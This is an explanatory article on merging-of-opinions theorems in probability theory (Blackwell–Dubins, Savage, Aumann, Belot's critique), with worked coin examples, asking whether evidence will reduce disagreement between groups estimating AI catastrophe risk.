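# Merging-of-opinions theorems and whether disagreement about AI risk will shrink with evidence

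## The claim that evidence will wash out differences in starting opinion

Merging of opinions is a topic in probability theory about when people who start with different probabilities and see the same evidence must end up with nearly the same probabilities. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem in 1962. The topic bears on whether more evidence must bring together people who disagree about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, one group (here called the concerned group) put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and another (the sceptical group) put it at about 0.1%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

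In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart call the claim that rational people who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements the "optimistic thesis about learning". They suspect that many ordinary practices, from activism to mediation, rest on something like this thesis, but they argue that it is false. Theorems do support a more careful version that spells out its assumptions.

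### Opinions as probabilities

In this literature, a probability measures how strongly one person believes something. The statistician Leonard Savage tied the idea to betting in a 1959 London lecture, which opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). A person's probability for a claim divided by their probability for its negation gives the odds they would just barely be willing to offer on the claim. The concerned group's probability of 20% is equivalent to odds of 0.25, or one to four, and the sceptical group's 0.1% to odds of about 0.001. The two probabilities differ by about 20 percentage points, but the concerned group's odds are more than 200 times the sceptical group's.

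A coin is either fair or loaded, and a loaded coin lands heads three times in four. Ada thinks it 50% likely that the coin is loaded, and Ben thinks it 10% likely. These are their priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence. The coin lands heads, and both update by conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that the new probability of a claim is its old probability given the evidence. Ada had given heads a probability of 0.625, of which 0.375 came from the possibility that the coin is loaded, so Ada's posterior (the probability after the evidence) is 0.375 / 0.625, or 60%. The same calculation takes Ben from 10% to about 14%.

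There is a quicker way to get there. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For one head it is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, and for one tail it is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Conditionalization then comes down to a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Ada's odds go from 1 to 1.5, and Ben's go from 1/9 to 1/6. Since both accept the same likelihood ratios, every toss multiplies their odds by the same number, so Ada's odds are always nine times Ben's. Their probabilities still converge, because a factor of nine in the odds makes less difference to a probability as the odds become very large or very small.

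| Tosses seen | Combined likelihood ratio | Ada: loaded | Ben: loaded | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 1 head | 1.5 | 60% | 14.3% | 45.7 |
| 30 heads, 10 tails | 187 | 99.5% | 95.4% | 4.1 |
| 60 heads, 20 tails | about 35,000 | 99.997% | 99.97% | 0.02 |

The first toss moves both people in the same direction but widens the gap between them in percentage points. Merging is a long-run result, so the gap need not shrink at every step.

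The theorems concern probability assignments over whole sequences of observations, rather than opinions about a single hypothesis like those Ada and Ben have held so far. Such an assignment gives a probability to every event that an endless series of tosses might contain. Ada's opinions already determine one. For example, the probability of heads, heads, tails on the next three tosses is 14.1% for a loaded coin and 12.5% for a fair one, and Ada gives each half the weight, which makes 13.3%. Ben's probability is 12.7%. The assignment also covers events that no finite number of tosses can decide, such as the share of heads approaching three quarters as the tosses continue forever. Ada gives that event 50% and Ben gives it 10%.

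Total variation distance measures how far apart two such assignments are by taking the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It runs from 0, full agreement, to 1. For the next toss alone, the distance between Ada and Ben at the start is 0.1, because Ada expects heads with probability 62.5% and Ben with 52.5%. Over the whole future the distance is 0.4, because their largest disagreement is about the long-run share of heads. After the 80 tosses in the table's last row, the distance over the whole remaining future has dropped to about 0.0002.

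### Why statisticians wanted opinions to merge

Interest in merging grew out of a dispute over the foundations of statistics. If probabilities are personal, two scientists can reach different conclusions from the same data without either making a mistake. It is then unclear what makes science objective.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, described two camps that thought it fatal to personal probability that reasonable people could disagree. One camp held that evidence supports a conclusion to a definite degree, much as premises imply a conclusion in logic, and so leaves no more room for dispute than logic does. The other held that a probability is a property of a physical system, like the length of a stick, and that reasonable people can measure it. Savage thought that neither camp had carried out its programme, and he was willing to accept some disagreement.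 He suggested that some of the disagreement we see does not come from dishonesty, bad reasoning or poor communication.

But Savage also had a positive answer. Suppose that several hypotheses each fix the chances of a long run of independent observations. The likelihood ratio of the true hypothesis against a rival is a product with one factor for each observation, so its logarithm is a sum. Savage proved that the average term is positive, and the law of large numbers then makes it nearly certain that the ratio will eventually pass any given bound. If Ada and Ben's coin is loaded, the average term is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13, so the odds on "loaded" typically grow by about 14% per toss.

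The result has two exceptions. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever anyone observes. And if two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to every observation, no amount of data will help a person choose between them. Otherwise, Savage concluded, enough evidence is almost sure to bring any two opinions very close, provided that neither is extreme. In the 1959 lecture he applied this to science, arguing that whatever objectivity we have in practice comes from the tendency of diverse opinions to converge as evidence accumulates.

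Savage claimed only that evidence makes opinions similar, not identical. He added that for any programme of observation fixed in advance, there are pairs of opinions, neither of them extreme in any precise sense, that it cannot be expected to bring together. Suppose Cleo starts with a probability of one in a billion that the coin is loaded. After the 80 tosses that leave Ada and Ben almost certain that it is loaded, Cleo's probability is about 0.0035%, even though Cleo has ruled nothing out and has calculated correctly. More tosses would convince Cleo, but for any number of tosses, someone with a small enough prior would remain unconvinced.

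Savage also used this point against the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had argued that if large samples make the prior irrelevant, it should be possible to draw conclusions from the data alone. Savage replied, in a discussion published with colleagues, that convergence is not uniform. Data swamp some priors long before others, so we cannot assume that a large body of evidence leaves only a narrow range of opinion open.

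For working scientists, the more useful question is when they can safely ignore a prior. Savage returned to this question in 1963, with two co-authors, in describing the principle of stable estimation. Roughly, a strongly slanted prior does little harm if the data are informative enough and the prior is neither very small in the region the data favour nor sharply peaked elsewhere. How much harm it does also depends on what one wants to forecast. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who at first expects heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects heads 89% of the time. Neither rules out any possible bias of the coin. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. But the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen only from 0.99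 to 0.23, because they still disagree about whether the long-run share of heads is slightly above or slightly below the share seen so far.

Ada, Ben and Cleo had a large advantage because they agreed on how probable each toss was under each hypothesis. Savage thought such agreement was common in statistical work but warned against relying on it. According to the lecture, these probabilities are opinions too, and experienced statisticians often treat them as convenient approximations. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem instead allows two people to disagree about the probability of every observation, as long as they agree on which events are possible.

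### The wash-out argument about AI risk

Carried over to AI, this line of thought gives an argument that the disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptical group will wash out. It has five premises:

1. The parties conditionalize.
2. Neither party rules out what the other thinks possible.
3. The parties see the same observations.
4. The observations settle the question.
5. Enough observations arrive before anyone has to decide what to do.

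If all five hold, the two groups should have nearly the same probability of catastrophe by the time it matters.

Premises 1 to 3 are close to what Blackwell and Dubins assumed, and they imply agreement about future observations. Premise 4 is needed to extend that agreement to the question people care about. For example, suppose that Ada and Ben also disagree about which of two mints struck the coin, and that both think the two mints are equally likely to produce loaded coins. They can toss the coin forever, agree perfectly about every future toss, and still disagree about the mint. Premise 5 adds a date, which the theorem can't provide because it only describes what happens in the limit, however long that takes.

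None of the premises obviously holds in the case of AI. Premise 1 describes an idealized reasoner who, as Savage told the London audience, never makes mistakes, as real people do. Premise 2 applies to every event in the stream of observations, including whatever detailed story the other side tells about how AI will develop. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% probability can still give no probability at all to the particular course of events that a rival expects. Premise 3 is doubtful because a researcher inside an AI company sees test results that an outside forecaster does not.

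Premise 4 is odd here because extinction would settle the question but leave nobody to update on it, and survival to 2100 would settle it too late to guide earlier decisions. The argument therefore depends on earlier, less direct evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave, and on the assumption that both groups' estimates are sensitive to that evidence. Premise 5 also matters here, because a stream of observations can be informative in the long run but provide very little information within ten years.

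If a premise of the theorem fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but the two groups might still come to agree. They might persuade each other, or one dramatic event might shift the opinions of both.

### How merging differs from Aumann's agreement theorem

A better-known theorem about disagreement is easy to confuse with this one. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they have different information. Common knowledge is a strong condition. It requires that both people know the posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end.

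Aumann also uses a coin as an illustration. Two people start out thinking every possible bias equally likely, and each makes one toss in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In a harder version, each makes four tosses, one getting three heads and the other three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other made. They again announce 2/3 and 1/3, but now neither can work out the other's evidence from the number alone. Aumann's theorem implies that if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they will keep revising them until they are equal.

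The proof is short and relies on the common prior only in its last step. It starts with the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. This event divides into pieces according to what the first person might have observed, and that person's posterior for the disputed claim is the same number in every piece. The prior probability of the claim within the whole event is an average of these posteriors, so it must be that number too. Dividing the same event according to what the second person might have observed gives the second person's number. Because the two people share a prior, the two numbers are equal. If their priors differed, each number would be the probability of the claim under that person's own prior, and the two could differ.

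In merging theorems, by contrast, the priors differ and the information is shared. If the two groups in the AI study disagree only because they know different things, they should be able to close the gap by talking, without waiting for new evidence. If they start from different priors, exchanging probabilities is not guaranteed to close it. Aumann made the same distinction, remarking that it makes sense to reconcile two people's probabilities when they are in effect exchanging information, but not when the differences in their priors are "innate". In that case, the hope of agreement depends on what both sides observe later.

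## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and how it is proved

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published their theorem in a five-page paper in September 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes it: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." The theorem defines "not too opinionated" precisely and specifies that the agents will agree about future observations.

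### What the theorem promises

Suppose that Ada, with probabilities P, and Ben, with probabilities Q, watch the same endless stream of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if Ben gives probability zero to every event that Ada does. Ben may think an event is a thousand times more likely than Ada does, but she must give a positive probability to every event that he considers possible.

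After n observations, each of them conditionalizes on what they have both seen, and so arrives at new probabilities for the entire remaining future. Let d_n be the total variation distance between these two forecasts. The theorem is then:

*If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d_n goes to 0 as n grows, Q-almost surely.*

"Q-almost surely" means with probability 1 according to Ben, whose probabilities might be badly wrong. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the two people agree on which events have probability zero, and d_n goes to 0 with probability 1 according to Ada as well.

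Blackwell and Dubins described this mutual case as two people who are both certain that after enough observations their opinions will "become and remain close to each other". For any tolerance, say 0.01, there is a single point after which Ada's and Ben's probabilities for every future event, however complicated, never differ by more than 0.01.

The theorem's assumptions are much weaker than those of Savage's earlier result. The observations can depend on one another in any way, and their pattern can change over time. They need not be repeated trials, or even of the same kind. The first could be a coin toss, the second a score on an AI benchmark, and the third a government's decision.

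The theorem also requires two technical conditions. First, probabilities must be countably additive, which means that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Second, P must define a forecast of the future for every possible past. Blackwell and Dubins called this second condition mild and thought that it held for "all natural probabilities known to us".

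The paper generalized an earlier result of Blackwell's about the digits of an unknown number. Digits are a good example because they are not repeated trials. Suppose Ada thinks every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while Ben favours large numbers, with a probability density that rises in a straight line from 0 to 2. The distance between their forecasts starts at 0.25. They then hear the decimals one by one, and after the first two, 7 and 3, both know that the number lies between 0.73 and 0.74. Ben's density rises only from 1.46 to 1.48 over that range, so he forecasts the remaining digits almost exactly as Ada does, and the distance drops to about 0.002.

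Savage pointed out a special case to Blackwell and Dubins. Suppose both people treat the observations as repeated trials with a fixed but unknown chance, and differ only in their priors about that chance. Then absolute continuity holds between their forecasts of the stream exactly when it holds between their priors, which are much easier to compare. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, states the theorem in this form. For a coin of unknown bias, the two people eventually give similar probabilities to events such as heads on more than half of the remaining tosses, or a long-run share of heads of exactly one half.

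Blackwell and Dubins cautioned that the forecasts that merge are those that take the observations into account. Before seeing any tosses of a coin, Ada and Ben disagree exactly as much about the tosses from the thousandth onwards as about the tosses from the first onwards. Their forecasts of the later tosses merge because of what they learn from the earlier ones.

### The idea of the proof

A bet shows why the theorem should be true. Suppose that Ada offers bets on each observation at odds that Ada considers fair. Ben starts with one dollar and, before each observation, spreads all the money over the possible outcomes in proportion to Ben's own probabilities. After n observations, Ben's money comes to exactly

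Z_n = Q(the first n observations) / P(the first n observations)

This is Ben's probability for everything seen so far, divided by Ada's. If their forecasts for the next observation kept differing substantially, Ben would be certain of becoming rich without limit. Ada would be certain that he would not, because nobody can expect to grow endlessly rich from fair bets. Ben would then give positive probability to an event that Ada gives probability zero, which absolute continuity forbids. QuantEcon credits Miller and Sanchirico with an alternative proof, published in 1999, and with interpreting lasting disagreement as an opportunity for bets that both sides think favourable.

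### The proof in steps

The proof in QuantEcon's lecture follows Z_n as the observations come in. The proof is easiest to follow with the coin from the opening example. Ada thinks the coin is 50% likely to be loaded and Ben thinks 10%, so Ada gives heads on the first toss a probability of 0.625 and Ben gives it 0.525.

**Z_n is a martingale.** A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything observed so far, equals its present value. Z_n starts at 1. If the first toss lands heads, it becomes 0.525 / 0.625 = 0.84, and if tails, 0.475 / 0.375, or about 1.27. By Ada's probabilities, the expected value is 0.625 × 0.84 + 0.375 × 1.27, which is 1 again. This always works because taking the average multiplies each possible ratio by Ada's probability for that outcome. That cancels the denominator and leaves Ben's probabilities, which add up to 1.

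**Z_n converges.** A theorem of Joseph Doob's implies that a nonnegative martingale converges almost surely to a finite limit. If it kept swinging between a low level and a high one, a gambler could make a sure profit from a fair game by buying at the low level and selling at the high one. Call the limit Z_∞. In the example, the long-run share of heads eventually shows which coin it is, and Z_∞ is the ratio of the two priors for that coin: 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 if it is loaded, and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 if it is fair.

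The limit isn't 1 in either case, so Ada and Ben never come to agree about how probable the past was. Their predictions about the future still converge, because once the ratio has almost stopped changing, there is little room for the next observations to be much more probable for one of them than for the other.

The proof also needs Z_∞ to fully determine how Ben's probabilities differ from Ada's, which absolute continuity guarantees. Ben's probability for any event is then Ada's average of Z_∞, with Z_∞ counted as zero in cases where the event doesn't happen. For example, Ben's probability that the coin is loaded is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It also follows that Z_n is Ada's expected value of Z_∞ given the first n observations.

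Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which this fails. One person is certain that a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and another is certain that the chance is 1/3. The ratio of the second person's probability for the tosses so far to the first's halves with every head and doubles with every tail. Under the first person's probabilities, the ratio is still a martingale, with an expected value of 1 after any number of tosses. But the first person expects twice as many heads as tails, and is therefore certain that the ratio will go to 0, a limit that retains no information about the second person's opinions.

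**The distance d_n depends on how far the ratio still has to move.** For any complete future, the ratio of Ben's new probability to Ada's is Z_∞ / Z_n, which is the ratio for the whole stream divided by the part that the past has already contributed. Ben and Ada disagree most about the event made up of all the futures that Ben thinks likelier than Ada does. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, Ben's excess on that event equals Ben's shortfall everywhere else. The total variation distance is therefore half of Ada's average of the difference between the ratio and 1, ignoring its sign. Multiplying top and bottom by Z_n gives the formula at the centre of the proof:

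d_n = (Ada's expected value of |Z_∞ − Z_n|, given the first n observations) / (2 × Z_n)

Before the first toss, Z_0 is 1 and Z_∞ will be either 0.2 or 1.8, so the expected movement is 0.8 and d_0 is 0.4. After one head, Ada's probability that the coin is loaded is 60% and the ratio is 0.84. The ratio will move by 0.64 if the coin is loaded and by 0.96 if it is fair, or 0.768 on average, so d_1 is 0.768 / (2 × 0.84), or about 0.457. After 30 heads and 10 tails, Ada is 99.5% sure that the coin is loaded. The ratio is about 0.21, close to its limit of 0.2 for a loaded coin, and d_40 is about 0.04.

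**The denominator stays away from zero.** The formula divides by Z_n, so the argument could fail if Z_n approached zero. Ben's probability that Z_∞ is zero equals Ada's average of Z_∞ over the cases in which it is zero, and that average is zero. Ben is therefore certain that the limit is positive. Ada may not be, because she may consider some streams possible that Ben has ruled out, and on those the ratio goes to 0. This is why the one-sided version of the theorem holds only according to Ben.

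**The numerator goes to zero.** Z_n converges, so on almost every stream the remaining movement shrinks to zero. But the numerator is an expectation over all the futures still open, and a tiny chance of an enormous Z_∞ could keep it large. To handle this, the proof picks a large number M and splits Z_∞ into the part up to M and the excess above M.

The part up to M is bounded, so the largest movement in Ada's estimate of it after any given point in the stream is at most 2M. This largest movement shrinks to zero as the starting point moves later. Ada's expectation of the remaining movement is never larger than Ada's expectation of the largest movement. Lévy's upward theorem implies that a person's expectation of any bounded quantity that the full stream determines converges to its actual value. The bounded part's contribution therefore shrinks to zero.

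The excess adds at most twice Ada's expected value for it to the numerator, and by the same theorem this bound converges to twice the actual excess. So in the limit, the numerator is at most twice the amount by which Z_∞ exceeds M. This holds for every M, and Z_∞ is finite, so we can choose an M larger than Z_∞, which makes the excess zero. The numerator therefore goes to zero while the denominator converges to a positive number, so d_n goes to zero.

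A shorter argument proves the slightly weaker result that Ben's expected value of d_n goes to zero, because it is half of Ada's expected value of |Z_∞ − Z_n|, which goes to zero. So Ben can expect the distance to be small after many observations. Only the longer argument rules out the possibility that the distance keeps jumping up again on rarer and rarer occasions.

The proof also suggests a test for the theorem's premise that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) proves that this premise holds exactly when Ben is certain that Ada's probability for the observed sequence, divided by his own, converges to a positive number. Even when the premise fails, the forecasts merge on almost every stream for which this ratio has a positive limit. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for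 merging.

### Two very different priors about a coin

Ada and Ben considered only two kinds of coin. The sceptic and the optimist in QuantEcon's simulation think that any bias is possible. Their priors belong to the beta family, which is convenient because the update rule is only a matter of counting. Someone with the prior Beta(a, b) forecasts as if they had already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n more tosses, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the probability of heads on the next toss is

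(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The sceptic's 11% probability of heads on the first toss comes from the prior Beta(1, 8), and the optimist's 89% from Beta(8, 1). Both priors give positive probability to every range of biases, so by Savage's observation each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

The simulated coin lands heads with probability 0.65. After 386 heads in 600 tosses, the sceptic's probability of heads on the next toss is 387/609, or 63.5%, and the optimist's is 394/609, or 64.7%. The gap between their forecasts after n tosses is 7 / (n + 9), whatever the tosses show, because both add the same counts to starting figures that differ by seven heads.

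The distance over the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. The long-run share of heads equals the coin's bias, so this distance equals the distance between the two posteriors for the bias. Each posterior is now a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.019, and their centres are 0.0115 apart, so about 23% of the area under each curve lies outside the other.

Two very narrow curves could each be close to the true bias without overlapping, so both people can approach the truth without their curves coinciding. The curves in this example eventually coincide because the gap between their centres shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, which is faster than their widths, which shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of tosses therefore cuts the gap for the next toss to about a quarter, but the distance over the whole future only to about a half. The table gives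 the average distance for a coin with a bias of 0.65.

| Tosses seen | Gap in forecasts of the next toss | Distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.778 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

The ratio Z_n converges, as the proof requires. After 600 tosses, the sceptic's probability for the exact sequence seen so far is about 1/59 of the optimist's. If the long-run share of heads is 0.65, the limit is (0.35/0.65)⁷, or about 1/76. The sceptic forecast the early tosses much worse than the optimist did, but this does not affect their forecasts of later tosses.

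Strictly speaking, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover a coin whose bias is fixed at exactly 0.65, because both people give that exact value zero probability. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees merging in that case. To get a case that Blackwell–Dubins does cover, QuantEcon ran 80 more simulations and drew each coin's bias from the sceptic's prior. The average distance was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. The slowest runs had coins that landed heads less than four times in a thousand. The optimist gives such coins so little prior probability that the optimist must see a very large number of tails before their opinion approaches the sceptic's.

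### Merging and weak merging

The table's two columns of distances correspond to two definitions. Forecasts merge, in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins, if the total variation distance between them goes to 0 over the whole future. They merge weakly if this distance goes to 0 for the next observation. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) introduced the distinction in work on whether players who learn from experience will settle into an equilibrium in infinitely repeated games and dynamic economies.

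Leike notes that under weak merging, forecasts that merge for the next observation also merge for any fixed number of steps, such as the next thousand. The disagreement over a thousand steps is at most about the sum of the thousand one-step disagreements, so it vanishes if each of them does. An endless future has unlimited steps, so small disagreements can add up to complete disagreement.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, treat both definitions as cases of one scheme, which compares forecasts on a chosen set of future events. Adding events to the set cannot reduce the distance between the forecasts, so merging implies weak merging. Weak merging does not imply merging, as an example with a coin shows. Suppose Dora knows that the coin lands heads with probability 0.65, and Eli starts out thinking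 every bias equally likely. Eli's forecast for the next toss converges to 0.65, so the two merge weakly. But Dora is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.65, while Eli always gives that exact value a probability of zero, since it is one point in a continuous range. They disagree completely about this event, so the distance over the whole future stays at 1 however many tosses they see.

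Weak merging without merging can also happen when neither person is learning anything. In an exercise in QuantEcon's lecture, one person expects every observation to fall around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The other expects the same spread, but around 2/√m for the m-th observation, so the difference between them shrinks over time. After 100 observations, the distance between their forecasts for the next one is about 0.08, and this distance goes to 0. The distance between their forecasts for the whole future stays at 1, because the differences shrink so slowly that an endless series of observations would still be enough to tell for certain who was right. If the second person's centre is 2/m instead, the differences shrink fast enough that the whole future contains only a limited amount of evidence for telling the two opinions apart, and the forecasts merge fully.

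Merging, unlike weak merging, guarantees agreement even on claims that no finite number of observations can settle. Leike's example is the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose an observer gives positive probability to the process that actually produces the ravens, and that under this process every raven is black. The observer's forecasts then merge with the true probabilities, so the observer's probability that all ravens are black goes to 1, even though the observer has seen only a finite number of ravens at any point. Weak merging would guarantee only that the observer comes to expect the next raven, or the next thousand, to be black.

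The difference matters for AI risk because the disputed event may be many steps away. Two people could come to agree closely, and keep agreeing, about what the next year's AI systems will be able to do, while still disagreeing completely about where AI development eventually leads. Agreement on short-range forecasts is consistent with both merging and weak merging, so we can't tell from it which is happening.

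### How disagreement can grow on the way to agreement

The first head in the opening example widened the gap between Ada and Ben, but a tail would have narrowed it from 40 percentage points to 28. An observation can even increase the distance on average, so people who know what the observation will be about, and how they will respond to each result, should expect to disagree more afterwards.

QuantEcon shows this with an example with five possibilities, numbered 1 to 5. Ada gives each of them 20%. Ben gives 0% to the first, 20% to each of the next three and 40% to the fifth. The distance between their distributions is 0.2, because they differ only over 20 percentage points, which Ada puts on possibility 1 and Ben puts on possibility 5.

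The first observation reveals whether the answer is in the group {1, 2} or in the group {3, 4, 5}:

| First observation | Ada's new probabilities | Ben's new probabilities | Distance | Chance, according to Ben | Chance, according to Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 50%, 50% | 0%, 100% | 0.500 | 20% | 40% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.167 | 80% | 60% |

Ben's expected distance after this observation is 0.2 × 0.500 + 0.8 × 0.167, or 0.233, and Ada's is 0.300. Both are higher than the initial distance of 0.200. If the answer is 1 or 2, the observation removes three possibilities on which they mostly agreed and leaves two on which they differ sharply. A second observation then reveals the answer, and the distance drops to zero in every case that Ben thinks possible.

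Such a rise is possible but not typical. QuantEcon checked every combination of heads and tails up to 400 tosses for the sceptic and the optimist with their beta priors, and found that both always expected the next toss to reduce the distance.

Liang presents a related theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) about people's estimates of an unknown quantity, rather than their forecasts of everything. It applies to two people who have different priors but agree on how to read the evidence. Higher readings must always favour higher values of the quantity, and one person's prior must lean consistently towards higher values than the other's. Each person then expects evidence to move the other's estimate towards their own, and expects more informative evidence to move it further.

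The first toss of Ada and Ben's coin shows the effect on a small scale. Ada expects it to raise Ben's probability that the coin is loaded from 10% to 10.9% on average, while Ben expects it to lower Ada's from 50% to 47.3%. Neither expects their own probability to change on average, because anyone who could foresee such a change should already have made it. So each can expect the same evidence to persuade the other, although at most one of them can be right.

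## Whose certainty the theorem describes

Under the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, two people's opinions merge "almost surely", but only according to their own probabilities. The theorem doesn't establish how likely they actually are to agree, because it doesn't include the process that produces the observations.

When there are infinitely many possibilities, an event with probability 1 is also not guaranteed to happen. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, someone who thinks a coin is fair gives probability zero to every particular infinite sequence of tosses, yet one of those sequences will occur. If Ada and Ben give probability zero to the same events, the theorem implies that both give probability zero to the set of streams on which their forecasts fail to merge. The actual stream could still belong to that set, in which case they would go on disagreeing without contradicting the theorem.

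### A coin that the theorem does not cover

This gap affects even the simplest example, QuantEcon's coin with a fixed bias of 0.65. The long-run share of heads is practically certain to be exactly 0.65, but the sceptic and the optimist both give that exact value probability zero. The theorem allows their forecasts to stay apart on any set of streams that both people give probability zero, and here that set could contain every stream the coin produces.

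The theorem does imply that merging can fail only for a set of biases with total length zero on the line from 0 to 1, because both priors have a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1. But a single point has length zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out 0.65 as an exception.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and a person's prior has a continuous, positive density around p. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that after a large number of tosses, n, the person's posterior is close in total variation to a bell curve centred on the observed share of heads, with variance p(1 − p)/n. Neither the centre nor the width depends on the prior, so a sceptic and an optimist who both start with such priors end up with posteriors close to each other.

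The probabilities in this result are those of the real coin, so it is a claim about what will actually happen. It assumes that the tosses are independent, with one fixed chance of heads, and that both people know this. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't need these assumptions, but it doesn't establish anything about any particular process.

The stronger guarantee can also fail when each trial has infinitely many possible outcomes. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews results that David Freedman proved in 1963 about repeated trials. If each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, a person's opinions will converge to the truth as long as their prior gives positive probability to every region around it. Freedman showed that this condition is not enough in the infinite case. For any two hypotheses, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every region around the first, but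 that makes a person more and more confident of the second as evidence comes in, even if the first is true. Before seeing any data, though, that person gives probability zero to the hypotheses under which the evidence would mislead them.

### Is the certainty reasonable?

Philosophers have warned for decades against taking this kind of certainty, which concerns opinions, for a statement about the world. In 1980 Clark Glymour wrote about the related theorem that a Bayesian's opinions converge to the truth. In a passage that Nielsen and Stewart quote, he says that "it only tells us that rational Bayesians are certain that he will" come to believe the true hypothesis. In 1992 John Earman complained that "almost surely" is sometimes used to sweep unpleasant facts under the rug.

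Belot goes further and argues that the theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they imply that a Bayesian must be certain of success even at tasks where failure is the typical outcome, and so cannot be reasonably modest.

The argument imagines a person who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it will eventually become constant. No finite amount of data can settle this, because any finite opening could continue either way. The person succeeds if their probability for "yes" eventually stays at one half or more when the answer is yes, and below one half when the answer is no.

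Suppose Ada gives a 50% probability to the digits coming from tosses of a fair coin, in which case they almost surely never become constant. She divides the other 50% among the sequences that do become constant, which form an infinite list. The first gets nine tenths of that 50%, the second nine hundredths, and so on.

An adversary who knows this prior can keep Ada changing her mind forever. To raise her probability for "yes", the adversary shows digits from a listed sequence that still fits the data. Each digit halves the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis and leaves the weight of that sequence unchanged. To lower her probability, the adversary shows a digit that contradicts the likeliest listed sequence that still fits. This cuts the total weight of the listed sequences by a factor of at least ten but only halves the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis. By alternating, the adversary produces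 a sequence on which Ada never settles. Before the first digit, Ada gave probability zero to the set of all such sequences.

Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. The result is worse for open-minded priors, those for which, whatever the data so far, some continuation would bring the probability of "yes" to one half or more and another would bring it below one half. For these priors, the sequences that cause endless wavering are typical in a topological sense. Roughly, this means that if two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, the player who wants Ada to waver forever can always succeed, whatever the other one adds. In a later essay, *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot repeats the charge that Bayesian approaches rule out humility about one's chances of success in some situations.

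The sequences in Belot's argument about reaching the truth can also keep two people's forecasts from merging. Suppose Ben gives only a 10% probability to the sequence becoming constant, and otherwise agrees with Ada. They agree on which events are possible, so both are certain that their forecasts will merge. But on one of the adversary's sequences, Ada's probability that the sequence becomes constant climbs back to one half or more infinitely often. A single digit can at most double her odds, so her probability lands between 50% and 67% each time. Ben's odds are always a ninth of Ada's, so his probability is then between 10% and 18%, at least 40 percentage points below hers.

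### Replies to Belot

Belot's web page for *Bayesian Orgulity* lists five published replies, which appeared between 2015 and 2018. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry disappears if we think of convergence as learning from a large but finite number of observations. At a finite stage, nobody has to be certain of success. In the original example of a coin that is either fair or loaded, Ada gives a probability of about 8% that, after 80 tosses, she and Ben will still differ by more than five percentage points about whether the coin is loaded. This probability approaches zero with more tosses but never reaches it. So the theorem leaves room for modesty in any inquiry that people can actually carry out. But the 8% is Ada's own probability, so Glymour's warning applies to it too.

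Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and three co-authors (2018) argued that Belot's standard of what is typical defeats itself, because it requires extreme opinions in advance about matters such as the long-run behaviour of observed frequencies. In the game with two players, one player can always add enough 1s to push the share of 1s above 99%, and on a later turn enough 0s to push it below 1%. A typical sequence in Belot's sense therefore has a share of 1s that never settles down. Anyone who used this sense of "typical" as a guide to what to expect would have to be certain, before seeing any data, that frequencies never settle, which isn't modest either. Cisewski and co-authors proposed a different kind of modesty, in which rival scientific opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve the dispute.

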